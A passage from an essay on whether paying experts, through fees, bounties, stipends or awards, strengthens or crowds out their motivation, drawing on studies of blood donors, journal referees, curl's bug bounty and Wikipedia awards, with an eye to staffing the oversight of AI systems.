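The British social scientist Richard Titmuss made the objection famous in *The Gift Relationship* (1970). He argued that paying for blood would make people less willing to give it and would attract donors with a reason to hide an illness. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000), a survey of the evidence, notes that Titmuss had no serious data on people's willingness to give. Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, two leading economists who reviewed the book, couldn't see why a higher price should reduce the supply. The worry about illness looked stronger after AIDS, and in the 1980s McLean and Poulton argued in *Good Blood, Bad Blood, and the Market* that the epidemic supported Titmuss's main point.

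Psychologists reached a similar idea independently. In 1971 Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle on three days and paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved on the second day. According to a critical review, *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, the paid students spent more of their free time on the puzzle than the others while they were being paid, and less after the payments stopped.

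*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 experiments. The usual measure was how much people chose to do an activity when they no longer had to. Rewards for taking part lowered this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. At 0.40, about two thirds of unrewarded people would do more than the average rewarded person, compared with half if rewards made no difference. Rewards for taking part or finishing lowered people's ratings of how interesting the activity was by much less, 0.15 to 0.17. Praise increased motivation.

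Earlier reviews by Cameron and Pierce and by Eisenberger and Cameron had called the effect largely a myth. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, replied that the first review was seriously flawed. According to Frey and Jegen's summary of the complaints, the reviewers had dropped nearly a fifth of the relevant studies as outliers, used the wrong control groups, and included dull tasks, in which people had no interest to lose.

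The last complaint makes paying for oversight seem less risky. If money mainly reduces people's enjoyment of interesting work, it should do little harm to the sorting of vulnerability reports, which Allbery thinks people do mostly out of obligation. But rewards can affect a sense of duty in other ways.

### Why a payment might put people off

Frey and Jegen think a reward weakens people's own motives when it seems controlling, but can strengthen them when it seems supportive. They cite Barkema's study of 116 managers in Dutch firms. Closer monitoring by a distant parent company went with longer hours, while closer monitoring by the managers' own chief executive went with shorter hours. The study did not randomize monitoring, so chief executives may have watched the less committed managers more closely. If Frey and Jegen are right, a grant that lets a software maintainer choose what to work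 on should weaken the maintainer's motives less than a fee with a weekly quota.

Payment can also discourage people by what it implies. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) considers a payer who knows more than the worker about the task or the worker's ability. The worker may then infer from a generous offer that the job is unpleasant, or that the payer doubts they will do it well without a push. This should matter more to newcomers than to experts, since someone who has refereed papers for 20 years already knows how tedious refereeing is.

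Finally, payment can make a good deed less convincing as a sign of generosity. When a lawyer takes an eviction case for free, colleagues see a generous person. If the lawyer receives $500, they can't tell whether the motive was generosity or money. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, point out that the lawyer may have the same doubt, because people often forget their motives and judge themselves by what they did. Pay can therefore have this effect even when nobody else sees the deed.

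### A small payment and a large one

Bénabou and Tirole put this last idea into a formula. If we set the cost of effort to 1 and leave out the wish not to look greedy, it becomes:

> average contribution = g + m × y + c × ρ
>
> ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + (s × y)²)

Here y is the payment for each unit of work, g is people's average generosity, m is how much they value money, and c is how much they care about looking generous. ρ (rho) is the credit they get, meaning how much an extra unit of work raises other people's estimate of their generosity. This credit shrinks as the payment grows, because observers increasingly suspect that people are working for the money. It shrinks faster when s is large, that is, when people differ more in their love of money than in their generosity.

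One of Bénabou and Tirole's graphs uses g = 4, m = 1 and s = 0.2. With those values, the average contributions of a group that cares a lot about its image (c = 14.6) and one that cares less (c = 6.7) are:

| Payment | Credit (ρ) | Cares a lot about image | Cares less about image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| 1 | 96% | 19.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 16.3 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 20% | 16.9 | 15.3 |
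| 15 | 10% | 20.5 | 19.7 |

In the group that cares a lot, a payment of 5 adds 5 units of work but halves the credit, which removes 7.3 units, so contributions fall from 18.6 to 16.3. A payment of 15 destroys most of the credit but adds 15 units, so contributions rise to 20.5. Any payment between about 2 and 12.6 produces less work than no payment. Large enough payments raise contributions because the group can lose at most the 14.6 units that came from image, while the effect of money keeps growing with the payment.

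The group that cares less about its image gives much less when unpaid, but gives more than that at every payment level. So the volunteers who respond worst to a fee may be the ones who were giving the most.

In this simplified version, a tiny payment doesn't lower contributions, but it can if people also dislike looking greedy. With the values from another of the graphs (g = 3, m = 1, s = 2 and a weight of 1 on each kind of reputation), the average contribution is 4.0 without payment, 3.0 with a payment of 0.5 and 5.7 with a payment of 3.

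Nobody has measured these quantities for referees or software maintainers, so an organization can't use the model to work out how large a fee has to be. The image weight c grows with the number of people who will hear about the work. This suggests that a fee puts more motivation at risk for someone who fixes famous software in public than for an anonymous journal referee, although the referee still has a self-image to protect.

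### Trials with small payments

Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *Pay Enough*, found something like the model's dip. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa a 50-question test and a fixed fee for coming. Students who received only the fee answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, about three US cents, averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 for students promised one shekel per correct answer and 34.1 for those promised three.

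In a second experiment, 90 pairs of high-school students went door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected the most, 239 shekels on average, compared with 219 for pairs promised 10 percent of their takings and 154 for pairs promised 1 percent.

The drops after small payments are only weakly significant, with p-values of about 0.09 and 0.10. Much of the drop on the test came from students who seem to have given up. Eight of the 40 offered a tenth of a shekel got no answers right, compared with four of the 40 offered nothing. Differences between students were also larger than the effects of pay. Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis in which the best and worst students at the same high pay level differed by 34 correct answers, while median scores at different pay levels differed by at most 13.

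Managers may not expect small payments to reduce performance. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for each correct answer by someone taking the test, and let them choose whether to give that person a tenth of it. Forty-six chose to pay. On the averages above, this would have reduced their earnings both through fewer correct answers and through the share they gave away.

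Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known trial, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (2000), took place at ten day-care centers in Haifa. Six of them began to fine parents 10 shekels, then under $3, for arriving at least 10 minutes late. Late pickups at those six rose from 8 a week per center to about 16 while the fine lasted, and stayed at 9 or 10 at the other four. After the six centers dropped the fine, they still averaged almost 19 late pickups a week each.

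The result suggests that a price can replace an obligation and that removing the price doesn't bring the obligation back. Gneezy and Rustichini offer a different explanation. The contract didn't specify what happened to parents who were often late, and parents inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would happen. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the trial in ten centers, and lateness again rose with the fine and rose further after it ended. But when researchers later asked people in online surveys to imagine the same situation, a fine reduced the lateness they predicted, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. What people expect to do can differ from what busy parents do, so the surveys don't refute the trials, but they make the effect look less general.

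In 1993, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss region about a nuclear waste site, and 50.8 percent said they would accept it in their own community. The researchers then asked again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year. Agreement fell to 24.6 percent, and the amount made no significant difference, although the median household in the survey earned only 5,250 francs a month.

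Frey and Jegen think the offer crowded out civic duty. It could also have made people think the site was dangerous, since the state was offering so much. Later survey results are mixed. Offers of personal compensation reduced acceptance of new power lines, but in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, a randomized choice experiment, economic incentives reduced opposition that came from wanting nuclear power without bearing its burdens. All of these results come from hypothetical questions, and a real offer of several months' income might be harder to refuse.

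Swiss volunteers more closely resemble the people an oversight body would want to recruit. Frey and Goette found that receiving any payment was associated with fewer hours of volunteering, but among those who were paid, larger payments were associated with more hours. The median payment was associated with fewer hours than no payment. This was an analysis of survey data, not an experiment.

### The blood trials change direction

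*Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, by Mellström and Johannesson, was the first direct test of Titmuss's claim about donors. They offered 262 Swedish students the health check required before giving blood. One group got no payment, another got 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could either keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity. The health check was accepted by 43 percent of the unpaid group, 33 percent of the paid group and 44 percent of the group with the charity option, but these differences could have been chance. Among women, the shares were 52, 30 and 53 percent, a statistically significant difference. About a third of the men agreed in every group.

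The charity option helps to separate the explanations because it let donors show that they weren't doing it for the money, without making the offer less controlling or changing what it implied about the health check. In that group, 29 of the 39 donors gave the payment away. That fits Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model if the women cared more about their image than the men did. Mellström and Johannesson are cautious about the difference between men and women because they hadn't predicted it and had only about 50 women in each group.

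Larger trials of actual donation found little evidence of the effect. *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2013) reviewed them and concluded that the World Health Organization's long-standing advice against paying donors should be reconsidered. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*, a paid day off work raised annual donations in Italy by 40 percent, and only one of the rewards, a free cholesterol test, did not increase donations. Macis writes that the earlier evidence against payment came from unrepresentative samples, surveys and artificial situations, and that the field trials found no loss of safety.

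In Argentina, Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, found that only the more valuable rewards increased blood donations. Across nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives, rewards brought in more donors, but a substantial part of the increase came from people who skipped a nearby drive that offered no reward, according to the abstract quoted by Blattman in *Markets in bloody everything*. A meta-analysis by Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) pooled a small number of experiments and found no reliable effect of incentives on donation in either direction.

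If expert volunteers behave like the American donors, a paid review program for one software library could take reviewers away from unpaid libraries. The program would look successful while the total amount of checking hardly changed.

Blood is also easier for the buyer to check than expert work. A blood bank can test each donation for common infections, so it can pay strangers and still reject unsafe blood. A review that reports no errors can't be tested this way unless someone has planted errors in advance. The finding that payment didn't make blood less safe is therefore weaker evidence about careless reviewers than it first appears.

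### Who applies when the job pays

The question so far has been how payment affects people who already help. A society that needs more overseers could instead create paid posts, but a good salary might attract people who are interested mainly in the money.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) tested this in a Mexican government program that hired people to work on development in poor municipalities. The program randomly assigned each recruitment site to advertise a wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and no less motivation for public service. It also made people more likely to accept a job offer, including in the less attractive municipalities.

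In Zambia, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied the recruitment message for a new community health job, stressing service to the community in some districts and career prospects in others. The career message attracted applicants who cared less about helping others, but only among the less talented, few of whom were hired. The people hired through the career message were more talented and just as keen to help. They did more work, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25 percent lower.

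Deserranno (2019) found more of a trade-off in Uganda, where a nonprofit was recruiting village health promoters. The trial varied what candidates expected to earn from the job. Higher expected earnings brought in more applicants and filled more vacancies. But people took the higher pay as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping were less likely to apply. Health promoters who cared most about helping stayed longer and performed better once hired.

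These results are compatible. The Zambian recruiters could choose the best of a large pool, so it hardly mattered that some weak applicants were attracted by the career prospects. The Ugandan job was unfamiliar, so people judged what kind of job it was from the pay. An agency that hires AI auditors could therefore offer a decent salary if it tests applicants' ability to find errors and explains what the public gains from the work. A high salary would be riskier if the agency took anyone who applied.

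The Zambian trial can't show how a career message would affect AI auditors' independence, because village health workers, unlike auditors, don't check companies that might later hire them.

### From half an hour to a career

Crowding out seems most likely when the payment is small and made for each separate act, and the work is interesting or admired. It seems unlikely when the work is dull and the pay is good. In Gneezy and Rustichini's summary of the psychological research, fixed payments that didn't depend on performance left people's interest intact. A steady stipend for a maintainer should therefore be safer than a few dollars per report.

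Most of these experiments involved acts that take minutes and need no training, whereas auditing an AI system takes hours and learning to do it takes years, during which people need an income. In earlier sections, Stern's biologists accepted lower pay to publish, and Stenberg went on working nights on curl while customers paid for support. Both cases suggest that a salary and a strong interest can coexist for a long time. Neither case shows how the same people would have felt without the money, but most of them would have had to spend their days on other work.

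The evidence on the quality of work is more mixed. A meta-analysis of 40 years of research by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) found that people's interest in a task better predicted how well they did it, while incentives better predicted how much they did. Quality matters most in a check. An auditor paid per report has a reason to finish quickly, while one who is interested in the work may keep looking after the form is complete.

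Bénabou and Tirole's model also implies that when volunteers give up hours they could have sold, a payment starts to make them look greedy only once it covers what they could have earned. An expert who could earn $200 an hour and accepts $50 for an hour is still giving up $150, and colleagues who know the going rate can see that. The same $50 for half an hour of unskilled help would look like a wage. But Gneezy and Rustichini warn that a payment need not be tiny to be insulting. Their example is a professor who gets an extra $200 a month in return for a smaller office, and who may be more annoyed than if the university had offered nothing.

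Even if payment doesn't weaken volunteers' motives, paying everyone can be an expensive way to get more help. Suppose 1,000 experts each give 100 hours a year for free, and a fee of $50 an hour persuades them to give a fifth more. The organization then pays $6 million for 120,000 hours but gains only 20,000, so each extra hour costs $300. Paying the full market rate only for the dull or urgent checks that nobody volunteers for would avoid most of that cost, but volunteers may resent a colleague getting $200 an hour for work they consider no harder than theirs.

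The greatest uncertainty may be how volunteers behave after payment ends. Deci's students lost interest in the puzzle after a single paid session, and the Haifa parents kept arriving late after the fine ended. But Lacetera and Macis (2012), in *Time for Blood*, found that Italian donors kept giving blood more often after they no longer qualified for the paid day off. Perhaps the day off helped them form a habit, while the parents learned from the fine that lateness cost little. An oversight program that pays its experts from a three-year grant would need to know which group they will resemble, but no trial has followed expert volunteers for long enough to tell.

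## Do experts check more when they are paid?

An experiment with economists who referee papers partly shows what volunteers do after payment ends. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, randomly divided 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* into four groups. The first had six weeks to send in a report, and the second had four. The third had four weeks and a $100 reward for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

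The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days, although referees faced no penalty for missing it. The $100 payment cut it by another 8 days. Publicity had a smaller effect overall, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash.

After the cash offer ended, the referees who had been offered it were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline. They behaved more like the Italian blood donors, who kept their habit, than like the late parents in Haifa, though the follow-up lasted only months. The cash got the journal its reports sooner, but it had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review, the quality of their reports, or their speed at other journals.

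### Eight more reviews per hundred invitations

*Critical Care Medicine*, a medical journal, tested whether money could also produce more reviews. For six months from September 2023, it alternated every two weeks between offering invited reviewers $250 and offering them nothing. Cotton, Alam and colleagues report in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* that people accepted 52.7 percent of the 414 paid invitations and 47.8 percent of the 301 unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in completed reviews was larger, at 49.8 percent of paid invitations against 42.2 percent of unpaid ones. It arose partly because 94 percent of those who accepted a paid invitation completed the review, compared with 88 percent of those who accepted an unpaid one.

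Paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. The journal paid $250 for any completed review, whereas the economists had to meet a deadline to earn their $100, which may be why the larger payment sped up reviews less. Editors gave paid and unpaid reviews the same median score, 75 out of 100, but scored only 205 of the 333 reviews.

For every 100 paid invitations, the journal gets about 50 reviews and pays about $12,400. It would have gotten 42 of those reviews for free, so the other 7.6 cost about $1,640 each. The true cost of an extra review could be under $1,000 or many times higher, because the statistical range for the effect runs from almost nothing to about twice the measured gain. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal* (Cotton and colleagues) estimates that paying for every review would cost nearly $150,000 a year. That would buy about 600 reviews, only about 90 of them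 extra.

The journal could also have gotten its 50 reviews by sending 118 unpaid invitations instead of 100 paid ones. That is far cheaper for one journal, but it isn't much of a solution when editors everywhere are already sending more invitations for each review they get.

### People who had already agreed to be quick

*Biology Open* got a much larger effect in a pilot from July to December 2024. Authors received a first decision with reviews after 4.6 working days on average, compared with about 38 under the journal's usual process. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?*, the journal recruited 80 reviewers in advance. Freelancers earned £220 per paper and had one working day to accept or decline. Others received a retainer of £600 a quarter to review whatever papers the journal sent them, up to three. Both groups had four working days to write each report.

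*Critical Care Medicine* made its offer to the people it would have invited anyway, many of whom weren't interested, whereas *Biology Open* asked only people who had already joined its pool and accepted its timetable. Reading a paper takes hours, so most of the month that *Biology Open* saved was presumably time editors had spent finding reviewers and waiting for them to start. The pilot shows that a journal can pay willing reviewers to work promptly, but it provides little evidence about how many experts a fee would persuade to review.

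*Fast & Fair peer review* (Gorelick and Clark, 2025) was a small trial of a scheme that paid reviewers, covering 20 manuscripts handled by two of a journal's ten academic editors. The two editors scored each review 0, 50 or 100, and every review got 100, so the scores can't show whether the paid reviews were better or worse than the unpaid ones.

The 2025 expansion is better evidence. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that people accepted 67 percent of paid invitations and 23 percent of unpaid ones. Of those who accepted, 98 percent of the paid reviewers and 87 percent of the unpaid reviewers finished. That works out to about 66 completed reviews per 100 paid invitations and 20 per 100 unpaid ones.

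The journal did not assign these papers to paid or unpaid review at random, however. Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025* that some papers went through the old, unpaid process because they came from a sister journal or because no contracted reviewer had the right expertise. Reviewers for the second group may be hard to find under either process, which would make the unpaid process look worse than it is. But the median time to a first decision for the whole journal, including those papers, fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 in 2025, and sorting the easy papers into the paid group couldn't have caused that drop.

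Gorelick, who edits the journal, also argues that it didn't become less rigorous, because it still accepts about a third of submissions. This is weak evidence because a journal can accept the same share of papers while missing more of their mistakes. None of the three trials planted errors to see who would find them, though that result would matter most for checking AI.

The journal at least controls quality more tightly than most. Gorelick told Wilson (2026), in *ECR Asks*, that it doesn't pay for poorly graded reviews or rehire the reviewers who wrote them. Ideally, Gorelick would have every applicant review an unpublished manuscript and compare the result with a model review. Gorelick had pushed for more than the £220, which was meant to be enough to make people put the review first. Smaller rewards, such as $20 or a bottle of wine, had not been enough.

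The fees in the pilot came to £16,820, or £841 per paper. That would have bought nearly four freelance reviews of each paper, so the retainers probably paid some people who had little to do. Staff time, software and legal work raised the total to between £50,000 and £60,000, though much of that was for setting up.

A fee may also work partly because it is rare. Rohlfing admits in *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) to giving a paid review priority and perhaps putting off or declining unpaid ones. If every journal paid, no review would get priority for being paid. The economists' trial found no such delay at other journals, but $100 for one report is a small change to a reviewer's incentives. A whole field paying £220 has never been tried, and it would probably bring a smaller gain per journal than *Biology Open* got by paying before others did.

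### Charging authors for the check

Some journals can cover reviewers' fees from what authors pay to publish. Jonas Kunst, a psychologist at the University of Oslo, founded *Advances in Psychology* on this model. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026) reports that the journal pays $100 (£75) per review, charges authors £1,950, and rejects about 60 percent of submissions. The charge for each accepted paper therefore has to cover reviews of two and a half submissions. If each submission gets three reviews, which is a high assumption, those reviews cost about £560, less than a third of the charge.

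More than 500 reviewers have registered, but the journal has published only 50 papers. Kunst says reviewers were easier to attract than authors, who need to publish in journals that employers recognize. The hackers who volunteered for water utilities similarly had too few utilities to help.

The model also gives the journal a financial incentive to accept papers. Authors pay only after acceptance, so the journal pays its reviewers but earns nothing when it rejects a paper. A firm that audited AI systems and was paid only when they passed would have a similar incentive to pass them.

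### Seven years of curl's bug bounty

In the cases so far, an editor chose the experts and paid them for their judgment. A bug bounty instead pays anyone who reports a genuine security flaw. The curl project's first attempt at one failed in 2018. The program that was going to collect the reward money from companies closed after struggling to get contributions (Stenberg, 2018, *to bounty or not to bounty*).

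A second bounty opened in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that runs such programs. At first it paid a few hundred dollars per flaw from donations. Later an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, and gave the project a share for itself. These are the figures that curl published after five and a half years:

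| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 73 | 15% |
| Real bugs, but not security problems | 92 | 19% |
| Not a bug at all | 311 | 65% |
| Still under assessment | 1 | |

The project paid $84,260 to 27 people. One of them, Harry Sintonen, earned $29,620 for finding 25 flaws, more than three times as many as anyone else. Stenberg called the program an undisputed success. The large share of bad reports was usually no problem, because the team could dismiss most of them in minutes.

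AI changed that. By July 2025, about a fifth of the submissions were obvious machine-written nonsense, others looked plausible but were wrong, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had fallen to about 5 percent. Each report took three or four members of the security team between half an hour and three hours each, and some members had only three hours a week for curl.

If each report took 3.5 person-hours to judge, the team would have spent about 23 hours for each real flaw in the early years and about 70 in 2025. The average bounty was $1,220, and most of the benefit went to the finder. The project received a fifth of the money, or about $4 for each hour of judging at the 2025 rate.

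The bounty paid only for true reports, but it also attracted false ones. If a report costs nine cents to generate, as in the scan that Contrast Security described, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 makes it worth sending. When a report took days to write, the bounty made sense because people had a reason to be fairly sure before they wrote one.

Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty rewards on 31 January 2026. The reason given in the project's notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, was "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Stenberg says the nonsense reports then stopped. The number of reports went up, and a larger share of them were real than in 2024.

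The money probably caused some of the trouble. But AI tools were improving quickly in the same months, and Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties on HackerOne, saw no surge of reports in 2025. Stenberg doesn't know why curl attracted more abuse than they did.

Ending the rewards doesn't seem to have reduced the number of real findings either. The bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in almost seven years, and curl was on course to publish about 88 in 2026 alone, with no bounty for nearly all of that year. Better AI explains most of the difference. Once flaws are that easy to find, a reward for finding them mostly creates more work for the people who have to judge the reports.

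Slow judging of reports also discourages good researchers. Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher, told Help Net Security that companies now take far longer to deal with genuine reports, and that the joy of reporting is "quickly dissipating". Shah doesn't expect to keep sending original research to programs that can't tell an experienced researcher from someone unknown who uses a chatbot.

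### Sponsoring the people who judge

Money can go to maintainers instead. GitHub launched GitHub Sponsors in May 2019 to let users donate to developers, and for a time it matched up to $5,000 of a developer's first-year donations. Sponsors usually don't ask for a particular piece of work, so their donations are closer to a stipend than a fee. Of the ways to pay people, a stipend should do the least harm to their own motives.

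The evidence that sponsorship makes developers more active is weak. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that sponsorship raised activity only briefly, and that activity then fell slightly. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that sponsored developers are more active than those who ask for sponsorship and get none, but this may only mean that people sponsor developers who are already busy. Many sponsors are active developers themselves, so part of the money circulates among people who do similar work.

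A fall in activity could mean that maintainers are checking more. A maintainer who spends a sponsored month reviewing other people's changes will write less code, and a study that counts mostly code will record a decline. Such a study would also fail to detect that a maintainer had neglected bug reports to build features that please sponsors. Finding out whether sponsorship increases oversight would require measuring reviews and repairs separately from new code.

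### How much checking a given sum buys

The two journals that published the share of invitations leading to a review give very different prices for an extra one:

| | *Critical Care Medicine* | *Biology Open*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per review | $250 | £220 (about $284) |
| Reviews per 100 unpaid invitations | 42 | 20 |
| Reviews per 100 paid invitations | 50 | 66 |
| Fees per extra review | about $1,640 | about $410 |

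The *Biology Open* price is too low because it counts the whole difference between people who had signed up in advance and people who hadn't as an effect of the fee, and because it leaves out staff costs. The other price may be too high for a journal that starts with fewer willing reviewers and so spends less on people who would have reviewed for free.

If a review takes five hours, which is a guess, $1 million in fees would buy about 3,000 extra hours of checking a year at the first price and about 12,000 at the second, or the work of two to seven full-time employees. An organization that needs a steady amount of checking might do about as well by hiring staff. Fees look better for work that comes irregularly or needs a different specialist each time, as journal reviewing generally does.

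This evidence comes from people who were already experts when they were offered money. *Biology Open* wants reviewers with a PhD and ideally at least five years of research since, and it relies on universities to train them. When it had no contracted reviewer for a subject, it asked for unpaid reviews instead. A newcomer needs a decade to qualify, so the trials, which lasted months, couldn't have detected any effect of pay on training.

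The payments are probably too small to have a large effect. Someone who reviewed a paper every month for *Biology Open* would earn £2,640 a year. Even Sintonen, the most successful finder in curl's history, averaged about $5,400 a year from the bounty. Payments like these can persuade a working scientist or programmer to give up an evening, but nobody would choose a career because of them.

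## Can awards and status replace pay?

Fees and bounties don't pay enough to build a career on, but people spend decades working toward honors that come with little or no money. *Knight Fever* (Frey 2005) puts France's state honors at 3,000 a year, four times as many as Britain's, and ranks universities close behind the military in their use of medals and titles. If honors could persuade people to become experts and check AI's work, a society might get its overseers very cheaply.

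### Why a medal can work where cash doesn't

The economist Bruno Frey argues that an award can cost the giver almost nothing and still be worth a lot to the winner. Some of that value comes from publicity. Companies tend to keep salaries quiet but announce their award winners, according to VoxEU's *Knight fever*. Some also comes from the giver's regard, which money can't buy. In 2005 the Balzan Prize came with a million Swiss francs, but Frey noted that few people had heard of it or thought it prestigious.

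Winners also owe the giver some loyalty, which Frey counts as an advantage over pay. This can be a drawback for oversight, because an AI developer that gave medals to its outside auditors would create loyalty in the people who are supposed to find its mistakes.

*Status incentives* (Besley and Ghatak 2008) gives a more formal reason why honors can succeed where bonuses fail. Suppose a hospital promises an auditor $10,000 for excellent work. The hospital can tell whether the work was excellent, but neither side could prove it in court. The hospital can therefore save $10,000 by denying that the work was excellent, so the bonus gives an auditor who expects this no reason to try harder. A medal costs the hospital nothing, so it has no reason to deny one to an auditor who earned it.

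Their model therefore predicts that honors help most where good work is hard to verify, as it often is in oversight. But the hospital still has to know which audits were good. If an audit reports no errors and nobody can tell whether there were any, the hospital can't award the medal fairly either.

Some of an award's value depends on the job market. *Academics Appreciate Awards* (Frey and Neckermann, 2008) suggests that awards could complement or even replace money in research, partly because they signal talent to outsiders. That signal would be less valuable if employers stopped paying for the talent.

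### Ten medals in a growing field

Rank is relative, so a medal is worth less when more people have one. Besley and Ghatak assume that its value falls steadily as the share of winners rises:

> value of a medal = u − λ × share of people who win one

Here u is the value of a medal that almost nobody else has, and λ (lambda) is how quickly the value falls. If both are 100, a medal that everyone wins is worth nothing. Suppose a field gives ten medals, everyone in it has the same chance of winning, and the field grows:

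| People in the field | Chance of winning | Value of a medal | Average value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.9 | 0.1 |

Each medal gains some value as the field grows, but each person's chance of winning falls much faster. The ten medals can never be worth more than 1,000 in total, so they do little to attract the ten-thousandth person. But a $50,000 salary buys as much whether 20 or 10,000 people earn it, as long as prices stay the same.

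Giving more medals helps up to a point. In the field of 1,000, 100 medals raise the average value per person from 1 to 9, and 500 medals raise it to 25. The average falls back to 9 with 900 medals and to zero with 1,000. A field that grows to 10,000 people could keep the average at 9 by giving 1,000 medals, but this assumes that people care only about the share of winners. If they also want strangers to know their names, 1,000 winners at a time is probably too many for that.

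The formula also leaves out the people who don't win. Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007), in *Contests for Status*, define a person's status as the number of people ranked below them minus the number ranked above. If 10 people out of 100 win medals, each winner has a status of 90 and everyone else has −10, so the total is zero. Awards can still make people work harder, because they compete for the top places. *Contests for Status* shows that the top rank should contain only one person, whatever the distribution of ability.

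In one version of the model, status comes entirely from earning more than others, and people can leave if it isn't worth staying. An organizer with a fixed budget then does best by rewarding a single top performer and paying everyone else just enough to make up for their low status and keep them from leaving.

One way around the limit is to give each small specialty its own top award. People probably compare themselves mostly with close colleagues, so 5,000 specialties could put 5,000 people at the top of their specialty. Frey observes that award givers keep inventing new awards. But a smaller specialty has fewer people to admire the winner.

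### Edelweiss for newcomers

The best evidence that an award can motivate people without any career benefit comes from the German-language Wikipedia. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus 2017) tested an award as a way to keep new volunteer editors from leaving. Each month for 11 months from September 2012, Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, then randomly picked 150 of the remaining newcomers. Each winner received a picture called "Edelweiss with Star" on their personal discussion page, and their pseudonym appeared on an official list. Respected senior editors backed the award, and nobody told the winners that they had been picked at random from the eligible newcomers.

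In the month after the award, 42 percent of the 1,617 winners were active, compared with 35 percent of the 2,390 editors who received no award. The gap narrowed to about 3 percentage points and lasted for a year. Most editors use pseudonyms, so employers would rarely have known about the award.

The winners also did more of the dull work. The share who discussed articles or rules with other editors rose from 13 to 19 percent, and the share who helped with policy and administration rose from 6 to 8 percent. This is encouraging for oversight, which needs people to do such tasks. Only 94 winners displayed the award prominently on their profiles, so many may have cared more about feeling welcome than about rank, although Gallus suspects that others were reluctant to show off.

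These effects are modest. An editor counted as active after a single edit in the month, and some winners later received higher awards, which may have helped the effect last. Choosing winners also takes time from the same kind of people the awards are meant to supply. People had to look at about 500 accounts a month to find some 370 deserving ones. At that rate, finding 150 winners means examining about 200 accounts, and 150 awards kept only 10 or 11 extra editors active the next month, or about one for every 20 accounts examined.

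Awards seem to have a larger effect on people who already do a lot. In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, Restivo and van de Rijt (2012) took 200 of the most productive 1 percent of editors on the English Wikipedia and gave half of them a barnstar, a badge that any editor can give another. Over the next 90 days, the median winner was 60 percent more productive than the median editor without one. The paper also gives the two medians as 2.94 and 2.21 times each editor's earlier output, a difference of only a third, but the 60 percent appears to be right if both totals include the month before the award. Other people then gave barnstars to twelve of the winners and two editors in the other group, although those twelve had not been more productive than the other winners.

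In a later experiment, Restivo and van de Rijt extended the awards to editors in the top 10 percent. Only the top 1 percent did more work afterward, and less active editors who received a barnstar were more likely to leave. This seems to contradict Gallus's result for newcomers. The Edelweiss came from an official committee and the barnstar from one unfamiliar account, so a newcomer may find the Edelweiss more convincing. Nobody has tested the two awards side by side.

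The giver's regard may also explain why none of the $1 awards in an experiment on the discussion site Reddit made people post more. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which ran from April 2025 to January 2026. Randomly chosen users were given awards by accounts that looked like either a person or a bot. Some messages praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, and others said the user had won a lottery. People who won a bot's lottery posted less over the next 12 hours than people who got no award.

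Gallus's winners were also chosen partly by lottery, but they thought someone had noticed their work. The result for the bot's lottery is shaky, though, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without the correction they had originally planned. They also suggest that Reddit's changes to its award system may have made awards less valuable to everyone.

### When an award lowers effort

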